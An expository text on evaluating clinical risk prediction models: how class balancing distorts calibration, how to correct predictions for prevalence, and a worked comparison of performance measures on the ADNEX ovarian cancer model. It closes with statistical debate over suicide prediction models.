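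Pinker's simulated model shows the size of the problem. Its scores are normally distributed, centred on 30 for patients who die and 20 for survivors. Suppose a developer trains it on balanced data and a hospital uses it where 5% of patients die. The figures below follow from the two distributions.

| Per 1,000 patients, 50 of whom die | As trained at 50% | After dividing the odds by 19 |
|---|---|---|
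| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Expected deaths | 408 | 50 |
| Brier score | 0.199 | 0.044 |
| Deaths flagged at a 10% threshold | 50 | 20 |
| Survivors flagged at a 10% threshold | 907 | 101 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | −0.051 | 0.009 |

The correction keeps the patients in the same order, so AUPRC does not change either. The Brier score is more than four times as high before the correction as after it, and far worse than the 0.0475 a model would get by giving every patient a risk of 5%.

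At a 10% threshold, the balanced model catches all the deaths, but only by flagging almost everyone. Its predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of 0.6%, so the hospital would be accepting up to 171 false alarms to find one death, when a 10% threshold implies accepting at most nine. Treating nobody would be better than using the model at this threshold.

Splitting the Brier score by outcome can make balancing look like an improvement. In this example, the balanced model gives everybody a higher risk than the corrected model does. Its mean squared error is therefore lower among patients who die (0.20 versus 0.80) but higher among survivors (0.20 versus 0.005). Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study that concluded that undersampling improved the probabilities by looking at the first type of comparison, among patients who had the outcome.

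### Logistic regression in 24 simulated settings

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the miscalibration with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to each patient's predicted log-odds so that the expected number of outcomes matches the observed number. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. After balancing, the formula for the odds implies an intercept of ln(prev / (1 − prev)).

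One simulation study covered 24 settings with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and a prevalence of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each setting, the researchers drew 2,000 training sets, fitted logistic regressions with and without balancing, and tested the models on 100,000 new patients at the original prevalence.

| Prevalence | Intercept from the formula | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
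| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often reduced AUROC, most of all when the outcome was rare and there were many predictors. With 2,500 patients and a prevalence of 1%, undersampling left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without for estimating up to 24 weights.

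Adjusting the intercept afterwards brought it back to about 0 in nearly every setting. This adjustment could not correct the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are spread out correctly. SMOTE in particular produced slopes below 1, which mean that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low.

### Ten clinical data sets

Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) checked in *Tipping the Balance* whether real data give the same result. They collected ten data sets covering more than 600,000 patients, with prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. The outcomes included diabetes, coronary artery disease, low blood sugar and death in intensive care. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing nothing but the balance of the training data. The 15 comparisons covered eight types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks.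 Each model had four versions, one trained on the original data and three on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. The test data kept their original prevalence.

The table compares the original version with the undersampled one for five of the models.

| Outcome and model | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.144 → 0.216 |
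| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.089 → 0.212 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.098 → 0.183 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.027 → 0.184 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.034 → 0.155 |

Across all comparisons, the median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The change for undersampling could be due to chance. The median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

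AUPRC also fell slightly. Koch Andersen and colleagues report a median change of −0.10 for both oversampling and undersampling, but this is probably a misprint for −0.01. No model's AUPRC fell by more than 0.07 with either method, and the median of the individual results is −0.01 for each.

AUROC improved noticeably in only one case, a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118.

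The calibration intercepts show which models the odds formula can repair.

| Outcome and model | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
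| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

For logistic regression, the formula is almost exactly right whichever balancing method the developers used. It also works well for the more flexible models after undersampling. It fails for the gradient boosting model after oversampling, where the predicted odds were only about 2.5 times too high, so dividing them by 21 would make the risks far too low. A likely reason is that a flexible model can memorise the copied patients individually, so predicted risks rise less for new patients.

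A sepsis data set gives another check on the formula because the models predicted survival, the common outcome. The intercepts after balancing were 2.53 to 2.54, and the formula gives 2.53. The balanced models underestimated survival and therefore overestimated death.

The results for two of the data sets are harder to interpret. Without balancing, the model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, whereas predicting the prevalence for every patient would score about 0.03. The original version of this model had probably already used class weights. It was also the only model whose Brier score improved with any of the three methods. For weekly low blood sugar, one model trained without balancing looked well calibrated but had a Brier score of 0.138. A well-calibrated model could not score that high at the stated prevalence of 9.6%, so the prevalence in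 the test data was probably higher.

### When balancing improves the ranking

Balancing does improve discrimination for some types of model. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) compared 30 combinations of model and balancing method across 18 simulated settings, with 2,000 data sets in each. The table shows the median AUROC at a prevalence of 2%, with the calibration slope in brackets.

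| Model | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 (0.90) | 0.82 (0.54) | 0.84 (0.72) | 0.84 (0.62) |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.84 (0.96) | 0.80 (0.14) | 0.80 (0.16) |
| Random forest | 0.78 (0.63) | 0.82 (1.18) | 0.81 (0.53) | 0.80 (0.48) |
| XGBoost | 0.82 (0.84) | 0.79 (0.52) | 0.76 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.22) |

Undersampling raised the AUROC of the support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between the two groups, by 0.13. With that gain it only matched logistic regression trained on the unbalanced data, so a developer could have had the same AUROC by choosing the simpler model.

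Oversampling and SMOTE also gave several models very low calibration slopes. A slope of 0.25 means the predicted log-odds are spread four times too widely. Carriero and colleagues recalibrated every model by adjusting only its intercept, which made the Brier scores similar but did not change the slopes. After this adjustment, undersampling with a support vector machine or random forest, and oversampling with a random forest, sometimes performed slightly better.

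When the comparison was repeated on 34,098 intensive care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days, every model trained on balanced data overestimated risk. A random forest trained without balancing had the highest AUROC.

Other evidence is more favourable to SMOTE, at least for some types of model. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark of 104 data sets by Kovács, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. The benchmark left out the strongest types of model. When Intharah and colleagues ran their own comparison with random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no clear difference to AUROC.

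### Moving the threshold instead

The most common argument for balancing is that it raises sensitivity. Software usually flags patients with a predicted risk of at least 50%, and few patients reach that when an outcome is rare. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues show this with data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 20% of them. At the 50% threshold, their logistic regression trained on unbalanced data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%.

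Balancing the data raised sensitivity to about 70% and lowered specificity to about 76%. Training on the original data and lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the prevalence in that data, had about the same effect. By the odds formula, a balanced model gives a risk of 50% to exactly those patients whose real risk equals the prevalence. Balancing the data and then using a 50% threshold therefore amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence, a value nobody chose on clinical grounds.

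Lowering the threshold does not change the predicted risks, so another doctor can choose a different threshold later. After the training data were balanced, net benefit was negative at thresholds of 30% or more.

*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* argues that a badly calibrated model can still be useful if doctors only need to pick out patients at very low or very high risk. This is true if a clinic treats the 200 patients with the highest predicted risk, because it then needs only the ranking. But a model trained on the original, unbalanced data usually ranks patients just as well.

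A better defence of balancing has to show an improvement after both models' thresholds have been adjusted. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) chose each model's threshold on separate data to maximise the F1 score. For BERT, a language model trained to find reports of drug side effects, oversampling raised F1 from 0.743 to 0.780. Moving the threshold cannot account for that gain. However, AUPRC fell from 0.800 to 0.783, and the test set had only 171 positive sentences. Class weights raised both measures, but AUPRC rose by only 0.010, less than the variation between repeated runs. Undersampling and SMOTE mostly made results worse. The study did not measure calibration.

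### Balancing the test data by mistake

Balancing does more damage to an evaluation if it affects the test data. Intharah and colleagues read in full 110 papers that applied SMOTE or similar methods. In 46 of them, the researchers had balanced the whole data set before splitting it into training and test sets. Copies of the same patient can then end up in both sets, or a synthetic patient can end up in one and a real patient it was generated from in the other. This overlap inflates every measure, including AUROC. More than 20 studies of preterm birth had reported nearly perfect results, which collapsed when other researchers split the data before balancing.

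In 46 of the 110 applications, the researchers also calculated their results on balanced test data. PPV and AUPRC then apply to a population in which half the patients are ill. In Pinker's simulation, AUPRC was six times as high at 50% prevalence as at 2.5%. Researchers assessed calibration in only two of the 110 applications.

### Using the odds correction at a new hospital

The same formula can adapt a model to a hospital with a different prevalence. It needs only the two prevalences, so the hospital does not have to collect individual patients' outcomes first. But it relies on the same assumption as comparing AUROC across sites, that patients with the outcome have the same mix of characteristics everywhere, and so do patients without it. Random undersampling guarantees this because it removes patients at random, but the assumption may not hold between two real hospitals.

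The assumption is plausible in an epidemic. Suppose that 5% of patients with a cough have influenza when a developer builds a model, and 20% do during an epidemic. If symptoms are distributed as before among patients with influenza and among those without it, each patient's odds of having influenza rise by a factor of (1/4) / (1/19) = 4.75. A patient whose predicted risk was 10% now has a risk of 35%, so the model's predictions need the correction.

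The correction makes predictions worse when prevalence differs because of case mix. In the earlier example of two clinics with different shares of smokers, the model's predicted risks are correct at both, although prevalence is 17.5% at the first and 7.5% at the second. The formula would multiply the odds by 0.38 at the second clinic, lowering the smokers' predicted risk from 30% to 14% and everyone else's from 5% to 2%. The model would then predict 32 cases per 1,000 patients there instead of the 75 that occur.

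A hospital can catch this mistake by adding up the predicted risks before and after the correction and comparing each total with the number of cases. At the second clinic, the uncorrected total already matches. The individual risks can still be wrong when the total matches, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Correcting for prevalence sometimes moves predictions in the wrong direction. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease built on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The formula would multiply the odds by 1.75, raising a predicted risk of 50% to 64%. But the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck. Its calibration intercept was −1.04, and adjusting for that would lower the 50% to 26%. Its calibration slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were also too extreme, and no single multiplier could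 have fixed them. Refitting the model's weights to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

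## An ovarian cancer model scored on 32 measures

Recalibrating or refitting a model can correct its risk estimates at a new hospital, but staff first have to notice that the estimates are wrong, and many popular measures would not reveal this. Van Calster and colleagues' guidance assesses 32 measures and applies them all to one model. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* with the same verdicts.

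The model, ADNEX, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It uses the woman's age, the type of hospital, six ultrasound features and the blood level of CA125, a protein that is often elevated in ovarian cancer. Van Calster and one co-author belong to the group that developed the model, using data from 5,909 women. A surgeon can use the estimated risk to choose between conservative surgery and the more extensive operation for cancer.

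The test data come from 894 women who were about to have surgery. They were recruited at five oncology centres and one other hospital for the original study, *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models* (2024). The tumour was malignant in 434 women (49%). ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.911 and an AUPRC of 0.895 (a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.49). But its predicted risks added up to only about 353 cancers, so 23% more occurred than it predicted.

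### Two criteria for a measure

Van Calster and colleagues ask whether a measure is proper, meaning that wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than the true ones. They also ask whether it has a clear purpose, meaning that it either describes only statistical performance or assesses decisions and weighs the harm of each kind of error as the decision threshold implies.

| Family | Examples | Measures | Meet both criteria |
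|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AUROC, AUPRC | 3 | 1 |
| Calibration | Observed-to-expected ratio, calibration slope | 6 | 6 |
| Overall performance | Brier score, scaled Brier score | 9 | 7 |
| Classification | Sensitivity, PPV, F1 | 11 | 0 |
| Clinical utility | Net benefit, standardised net benefit | 3 | 3 |

AUROC is the one discrimination measure that passes. AUPRC and the partial AUROC fail on purpose, because they mix ranking with usefulness.

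The two overall measures that fail, mean absolute error and the discrimination slope, are improper. Mean absolute error is similar to the Brier score but can favor a wrong prediction. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, predicting 30% gives an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while predicting 0% gives only 0.30. The discrimination slope is the average predicted risk among patients with the outcome minus the average among those without it, and predictions that are too extreme can increase it.

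All 11 classification measures are improper at most clinically chosen thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues showed this with 2,000 simulated data sets in which they knew every patient's true risk, with a prevalence of 30% and a decision threshold of 10%. They scored the true risks and ten wrong versions of them. One version pushed risks below the prevalence towards 0% and the rest towards 100%, so a true risk of 20% became 2% and a true risk of 40% became 94%.

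| | True risks | Distorted risks |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Brier score | 0.177 | 0.270 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.231 | 0.183 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.408 | 0.678 |
| F1 at 10% | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| Matthews correlation at 10% | 0.190 | 0.333 |

With the distorted risks, a patient whose true risk is 20% would go untreated, even though the treatment threshold is 10%. The Brier score and net benefit correctly get worse, but accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly), F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between classification and outcome) all improve. At a 10% threshold, using the true risks flags almost nine in ten patients, most of whom don't have the outcome. A doctor who chooses this threshold would accept up to nine false alarms for each case found, but accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed case.

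### Why F1 fails both criteria

F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity, can be written with counts alone:

F1 = 2 × TP / (patients flagged + patients with the outcome)

Flagging one more patient with true risk p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of this fraction and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2p is larger than F1, so F1 is highest when the model flags everyone whose risk exceeds half of F1. ADNEX has an F1 of 0.82 at the 10% threshold. Tuning it for the best F1 would therefore mean flagging only women with a true risk above about 41%, regardless of how harmful surgeons consider a missed cancer.

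Van Calster and colleagues list F1 as proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. By the rule above, this is nearly true in their simulation only because half of the best F1 (28%) happens to be close to the prevalence (30%).

F1 fails the second criterion because it leaves out true negatives, so it neither describes the whole classification nor weights errors by their harm. It also depends on which outcome researchers call positive. For the same women and the same classifications, ADNEX has an F1 of 0.82 when malignant tumours are the positive outcome and 0.76 when benign tumours are.

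### Four levels of calibration

The six calibration measures all pass, but they don't all assess the same thing. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The earlier example of a clinic where half the patients smoke, with true risks of 30% for smokers and 5% for everyone else, shows how much these levels differ.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the prevalence. A model that swapped the two groups' risks, giving smokers 5% and the others 30%, would still predict the right number of cases. The observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration intercept measure mean calibration. For ADNEX, the ratio is 1.23 and the intercept is 0.81, compared with ideal values of 1 and 0.

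Weak calibration also requires the right spread of predicted risks, which the calibration slope measures. The confused model would have a slope of −1 instead of the ideal 1. A slope between 0 and 1 means the risks are too extreme, which typically happens when a complicated model is fitted to too few patients. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so its spread was about right.

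Moderate calibration means that predicted risks match observed frequencies at every level of risk, which is what people usually mean by "calibration". An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee this, because errors in the middle of the range can offset errors at the ends.

Strong calibration requires correct risks for every combination of predictor values. A model that gave everyone at the clinic a risk of 17.5% would be moderately calibrated but not strongly calibrated, because patients' risks differ. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unattainable in practice. Researchers can partly check it by looking at subgroups, and the guidance includes separate ADNEX plots for women before and after menopause.

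### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the outcome on the vertical axis. If the predicted risks are correct, the curve follows the diagonal. The predicted risks are too low where the curve runs above the diagonal and too high where it runs below. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it means the predicted risks are too extreme.

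Researchers can sort patients into groups, often ten of equal size, and plot one point per group. The plot depends on how they form the groups, and one group can include patients with quite different risks. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve with a confidence band, which requires a lot of data. A common suggestion is at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, and the ADNEX study meets this.

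The curve for ADNEX is above the diagonal over almost the whole range. The calibration intercept of 0.81 gives a rough idea of the size of the error. Adding it to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so predicted risks of 10%, 50% and 90% correspond to real risks of about 20%, 69% and 95%, with the widest gap in the middle of the range.

Some measures reduce the plot to a single number. The integrated calibration index, for example, is the average vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal, and for ADNEX it is 9 percentage points. The index doesn't show whether the risks are too high or too low, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend the plot itself. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older check that gives a p-value for miscalibration. The test can miss large errors in a small study and flag trivial ones in a very large study.

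### What recalibration changed

Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated ADNEX by fitting two numbers, a and b, to the 894 women:

New log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

This moves every risk up or down and stretches or compresses the spread, but it leaves the women in the same order.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| AUPRC | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Observed / expected cancers | 1.23 | 1.00 |
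| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1, at 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F1 at 10% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Matthews correlation at 10% | 0.63 | 0.48 |

All the strictly proper measures improved, and the other proper measures improved or stayed the same. Most of the summary classification measures got much worse, so a team that judged the update by accuracy or F1 would have rejected it. The one exception was the diagnostic odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), which rose from 37 to 43.

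The counts show what happened. Recalibration raised most women's risks, so more of them crossed the 10% threshold.

| Women at the 10% threshold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 414 | 427 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 7 |
| Benign tumours flagged | 164 | 269 |
| Benign tumours not flagged | 296 | 191 |

The recalibrated model finds 13 more cancers but leads to 105 more unnecessary advanced operations, or about eight for each additional cancer found. A surgeon with a 10% threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary operations per cancer, so the change is barely worth making. Accuracy falls because it weights all errors equally, and the change adds 105 errors while correcting only 13.

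Calibration improved partly because Van Calster and colleagues fitted and tested the recalibration on the same women, which guarantees a ratio and a slope of 1. They fitted only two numbers, using 894 women, so the recalibrated risks would probably stay well calibrated in similar patients, but the table can't prove this.

Correcting the predictions barely changed net benefit, even though women with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 20%. Few women had risks in the range where the correction changed the decision, and for those women the benefits and harms almost cancelled out. The effect could be larger at another threshold.

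Expected cost, another utility measure that passes both criteria, was 0.355 both before and after recalibration. It is the lowest total per woman at any cut-off, counting 9 for each missed cancer and 1 for each unnecessary operation. The best cut-off was 6% before recalibration and 15% after. At a fixed 10% threshold, the same formula gives 0.385 before and 0.371 after. Expected cost therefore measures what a hospital could achieve with the best cut-off for its own patients, while net benefit measures what it gets if doctors take the predicted risks at face value.

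### The decision curve for ADNEX

A 10% threshold is commonly recommended for ADNEX, but not every surgeon would choose it. Discussions with clinicians in several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%. A surgeon who chooses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations per cancer, while one who chooses 40% accepts up to three for every two cancers. Throughout this range, the decision curve shows a higher net benefit for ADNEX than for giving the advanced operation to everyone or to nobody. Van Calster and colleagues advise drawing the curve only over the range of plausible thresholds, because a model's advantage at 80% is irrelevant if nobody would use that threshold.

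At 10%, before recalibration, the calculation is

ADNEX: 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.443

Advanced surgery for everyone: 434/894 − 460/894 × 1/9 = 0.428

The gain from using the model is 0.014, equal to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary operations. The gain is small for a model with an AUROC of 0.91 because half of these women have cancer, so a surgeon who would accept nine unnecessary operations per cancer does fairly well by operating on all of them. ADNEX can improve on that only by sparing women with benign tumours an operation, and it misses 20 cancers in sparing 296 of these women.

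### The same model where one in ten has cancer

Now suppose a hypothetical clinic with 10% prevalence uses ADNEX and gets the same sensitivity (95.4%) and specificity (64.3%).

| | 49% prevalence | 10% prevalence (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 72% | 23% |
| Net benefit of ADNEX | 0.443 | 0.060 |
| Net benefit of advanced surgery for everyone | 0.428 | 0 |
| Gain from using ADNEX | 0.014 | 0.060 |
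| Standardised net benefit of ADNEX | 0.91 | 0.60 |

ADNEX is about four times as useful to the second clinic as to the first, although its PPV is two-thirds lower there and its net benefit falls by even more. Most women at the second clinic have benign tumours, so operating on everyone does exactly as much harm as good. Using ADNEX spares almost two-thirds of the women who don't need the operation. Judging the model by its PPV would therefore lead the second clinic to reject it, even though it helps more there.

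However, the choice of 10% favors the model because, with sensitivity and specificity fixed, the gain over the better of the two simple strategies is always largest where prevalence equals the decision threshold. At 5% prevalence, the better simple strategy is to give nobody the advanced operation, and the gain shrinks to 0.010.

Sensitivity and specificity would probably not stay the same either. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies that tested the model. AUROC was not related to prevalence, but at the 10% threshold, sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where cancer was more common. A clinic with 10% prevalence would therefore probably miss a larger share of cancers than the illustration assumes and raise fewer false alarms.

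Two studies in populations with less cancer give an idea of the difference. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020) followed 4,905 women whether or not they had surgery, and about 20% had a malignant tumour. *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* (Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied women referred to British hospitals with symptoms and an abnormal scan or blood test, about 6% of whom had ovarian cancer. The last two columns of the table apply each study's sensitivity and specificity to a clinic with 10% prevalence.

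| Women studied | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 10% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to have surgery | 49% | 95% | 64% | 23% | 0.060 |
| With or without surgery | 20% | 91% | 85% | 40% | 0.076 |
| British, before menopause | 6% | 89% | 75% | 28% | 0.064 |

The gain is at least as large with the other two sets of figures, so the illustration's conclusion still holds. The PPV is much less certain. The British study also counted only primary invasive ovarian cancer, while the other two included borderline tumours and cancers that had spread from elsewhere. This may explain why the British study's specificity doesn't fit the trend.

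### Whether to divide net benefit by prevalence

According to Van Calster and colleagues, data scientists and clinicians may find standardised net benefit convenient for comparing studies, because its maximum is 1 at any prevalence. Decision scientists want a measure of usefulness to reflect prevalence, and they say that dividing by it also makes the result harder to interpret. A net benefit of 0.060 means 60 net cancers found per 1,000 women. Dividing by prevalence turns this into 0.60, which is a share of the cancers at that clinic, so a reader also has to know how many cancers there are.

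The ADNEX figures support the decision scientists. The model's standardised net benefit of 0.91 is close to the maximum of 1, but only 0.03 above the 0.88 from giving everyone the advanced operation. Dividing net benefit by prevalence puts the two clinics on one scale but ranks them in the wrong order for anyone deciding where to introduce the model.

Relative utility, a related measure, is the share of the possible improvement over the better simple strategy that the model achieves. It is 0.25 in the study and 0.60 in the illustration. In their review, Barreñada and colleagues expect a new centre using ADNEX with CA125 to have a net benefit between 0.05 and 0.65, a range that is wide partly because prevalence varies so much. They expect its relative utility to be between −0.12 and 0.78. A negative value would mean that the centre was better off without the model, and they estimate a 95%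 chance of avoiding that.

### What researchers should report

Van Calster and colleagues recommend four things for any test of a risk model:

- AUROC
- a smoothed calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of utility
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the outcome

The last of these shows where a model's predictions are uncertain. ADNEX estimated a very low risk for most women with benign tumours, while its estimates for women with cancer were spread from moderate to high.

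Researchers may add sensitivity and specificity, or PPV and negative predictive value, but only as pairs. Either measure in a pair is easy to improve alone. For example, flagging every patient gives a sensitivity of 100%. The guidance treats the Brier score and related measures as optional, and as more useful for comparing models on the same patients than for judging a single model.

The list has to include clinical utility because good discrimination doesn't guarantee it. *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models* also tested ROMA, which relies on blood markers, on the 894 women. ROMA had an AUROC of 0.85 but no clinical utility at any threshold below 27%, so a surgeon using a 10% threshold would gain nothing from it.

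Neither criterion requires a measure to be comparable between hospitals with different prevalence. The Brier score and net benefit both meet the two criteria, although a change in prevalence alone can change their values. Van Calster and colleagues address this separately by advising against comparing models on results from different populations.

### ADNEX calibration from one centre to another

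Of the 47 studies testing ADNEX that Barreñada and colleagues reviewed, 72% reported AUROC but only four reported calibration. The reviewers expect an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.98 at a new centre, but they had too little information to estimate calibration there.

The 2020 study by Van Calster and colleagues is the best evidence on how much the prevalence of malignancy varies between centres. Its 17 centres included two in Milan, where 1 of 91 women and 161 of 367 women had a confirmed malignant tumour. ADNEX was close to well calibrated on average, with a calibration intercept of 0.19 and a slope of 1.11, but calibration differed between centres. The researchers suggest this is because the centres see different mixes of tumour types, and tumours that differ in ways the predictors don't capture.

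The direction of the error also depended on which women the analysis included. ADNEX overestimated risk among the 1,958 women whom doctors monitored with repeat scans, only 2% of whom had cancer. Its developers had used data only from women who had surgery, who differ from women whose tumours look harmless enough to leave alone. A hospital that extended ADNEX from surgical patients to everyone with an ovarian tumour could go from underestimating risk to overestimating it without any change in the model.

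Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, examined the variation directly in 2,489 women, using the version of ADNEX without CA125. They merged some small hospitals to get 14 centres. Across centres, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%, and the average predicted risk from 10% to 53%. ADNEX underestimated risk overall, but it captured much of the difference in prevalence through the women's own characteristics, so a correction based on prevalence alone would have counted that part twice.

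An ordinary calibration plot pools all the women into one curve, with a confidence band that shows only the uncertainty in the average. Barreñada and colleagues fit a curve for each centre and combine them, which gives a second, wider band for where a new centre's curve is likely to lie. In their simulations, pooled curves were considerably further from the truth than those from the best new method, especially when centres differed a lot, but even the wider bands were often too narrow.

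They warn against calling a model "well calibrated" based on an average curve, because the model may overestimate risk at one hospital and underestimate it at another. For a hospital that wants to use ADNEX at a 10% threshold, the relevant calibration plot is the one for its own patients.

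## Suicide prediction, where most flagged patients never have the outcome

About half of the women in the ADNEX study had cancer, whereas about 15 in every 100,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year. At that rate, even if a model ranks people well, most of those it flags will never die by suicide. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can be useful.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies of 64 models, with more than 14 million participants in five countries. Most of the models had an AUROC of at least 0.80, but most of those predicting death by suicide had a PPV of 1% or less. *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?* (Whiting and Fazel, 2019) gives the ranges from that review.

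| Outcome | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 0.59 to 0.86 | 6% to 94% | under 0.1% to 19% |
| Suicide attempt | 0.71 to 0.93 | 11% to 96% | 0% to 78% |

Suppose that 20 of 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, and that a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 10 of the 20 people who die by suicide and 4,999 of the 99,980 who don't. Only 10 of the 5,009 flagged people die by suicide, a PPV of 0.2%. Flagging all 20 at the same specificity would raise the PPV only to 0.4%. To reach a PPV of 50% with the original sensitivity, the model could flag no more than 10 people who don't die by suicide, which would require a specificity of 99.99%.

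Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models' accuracy in predicting a future event was close to zero, and that health systems should not use them yet. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), sent to training bodies in England, states more bluntly that a PPV below 5% means the tools "are wrong over 95% of the time".

That misreads PPV. The model in the example misclassifies 5% of people, not 95%. A predicted risk of 0.2% means that one death is expected among every 500 people with that prediction, so the prediction is accurate if 499 of them survive. Flagged people in the example have ten times the average risk, and a health system has to decide whether that is enough to act on.

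### What staff do with a flag

*Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models* (Simon, Shortreed and Coley, 2019) and *Suicide prediction models* (Kessler and colleagues, 2020) reply that the PPV a model needs depends on what happens to the people it flags. Phoning 500 people to reach one who would otherwise die may be worthwhile, but admitting all 500 to a psychiatric ward would not be.

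Kessler and colleagues think the existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good, but they object to judging tools by sensitivity or PPV alone. They want researchers to start from a specific decision and calculate net benefit, and they point out that this requires evidence about preventive treatments that doesn't exist yet. The two sides are closer here than they look, because HCPLive's *Suicide prediction models show significant innaccuracy* reports that Belsher and colleagues also advised settling on an acceptable PPV before testing new models.

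### How high the PPV has to be

Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues (2021) tried to calculate that figure in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor, one year at a time for the rest of their lives. They divided people into 1,000 groups by true risk and set the totals to match national rates of 175 suicide attempts and 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year. About 9% of attempts are fatal.

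Ross and colleagues set the sensitivity and specificity of a hypothetical risk model directly and looked for the point at which using it became cost-effective, which they defined as costing no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life in full health. In their analysis, every flagged patient has a short appointment, which costs $76, and is then offered one of two programmes. The programmes' effects come from meta-analyses of trials and last for one year.

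| | Follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Safety plan, about four phone calls | About 12 sessions |
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
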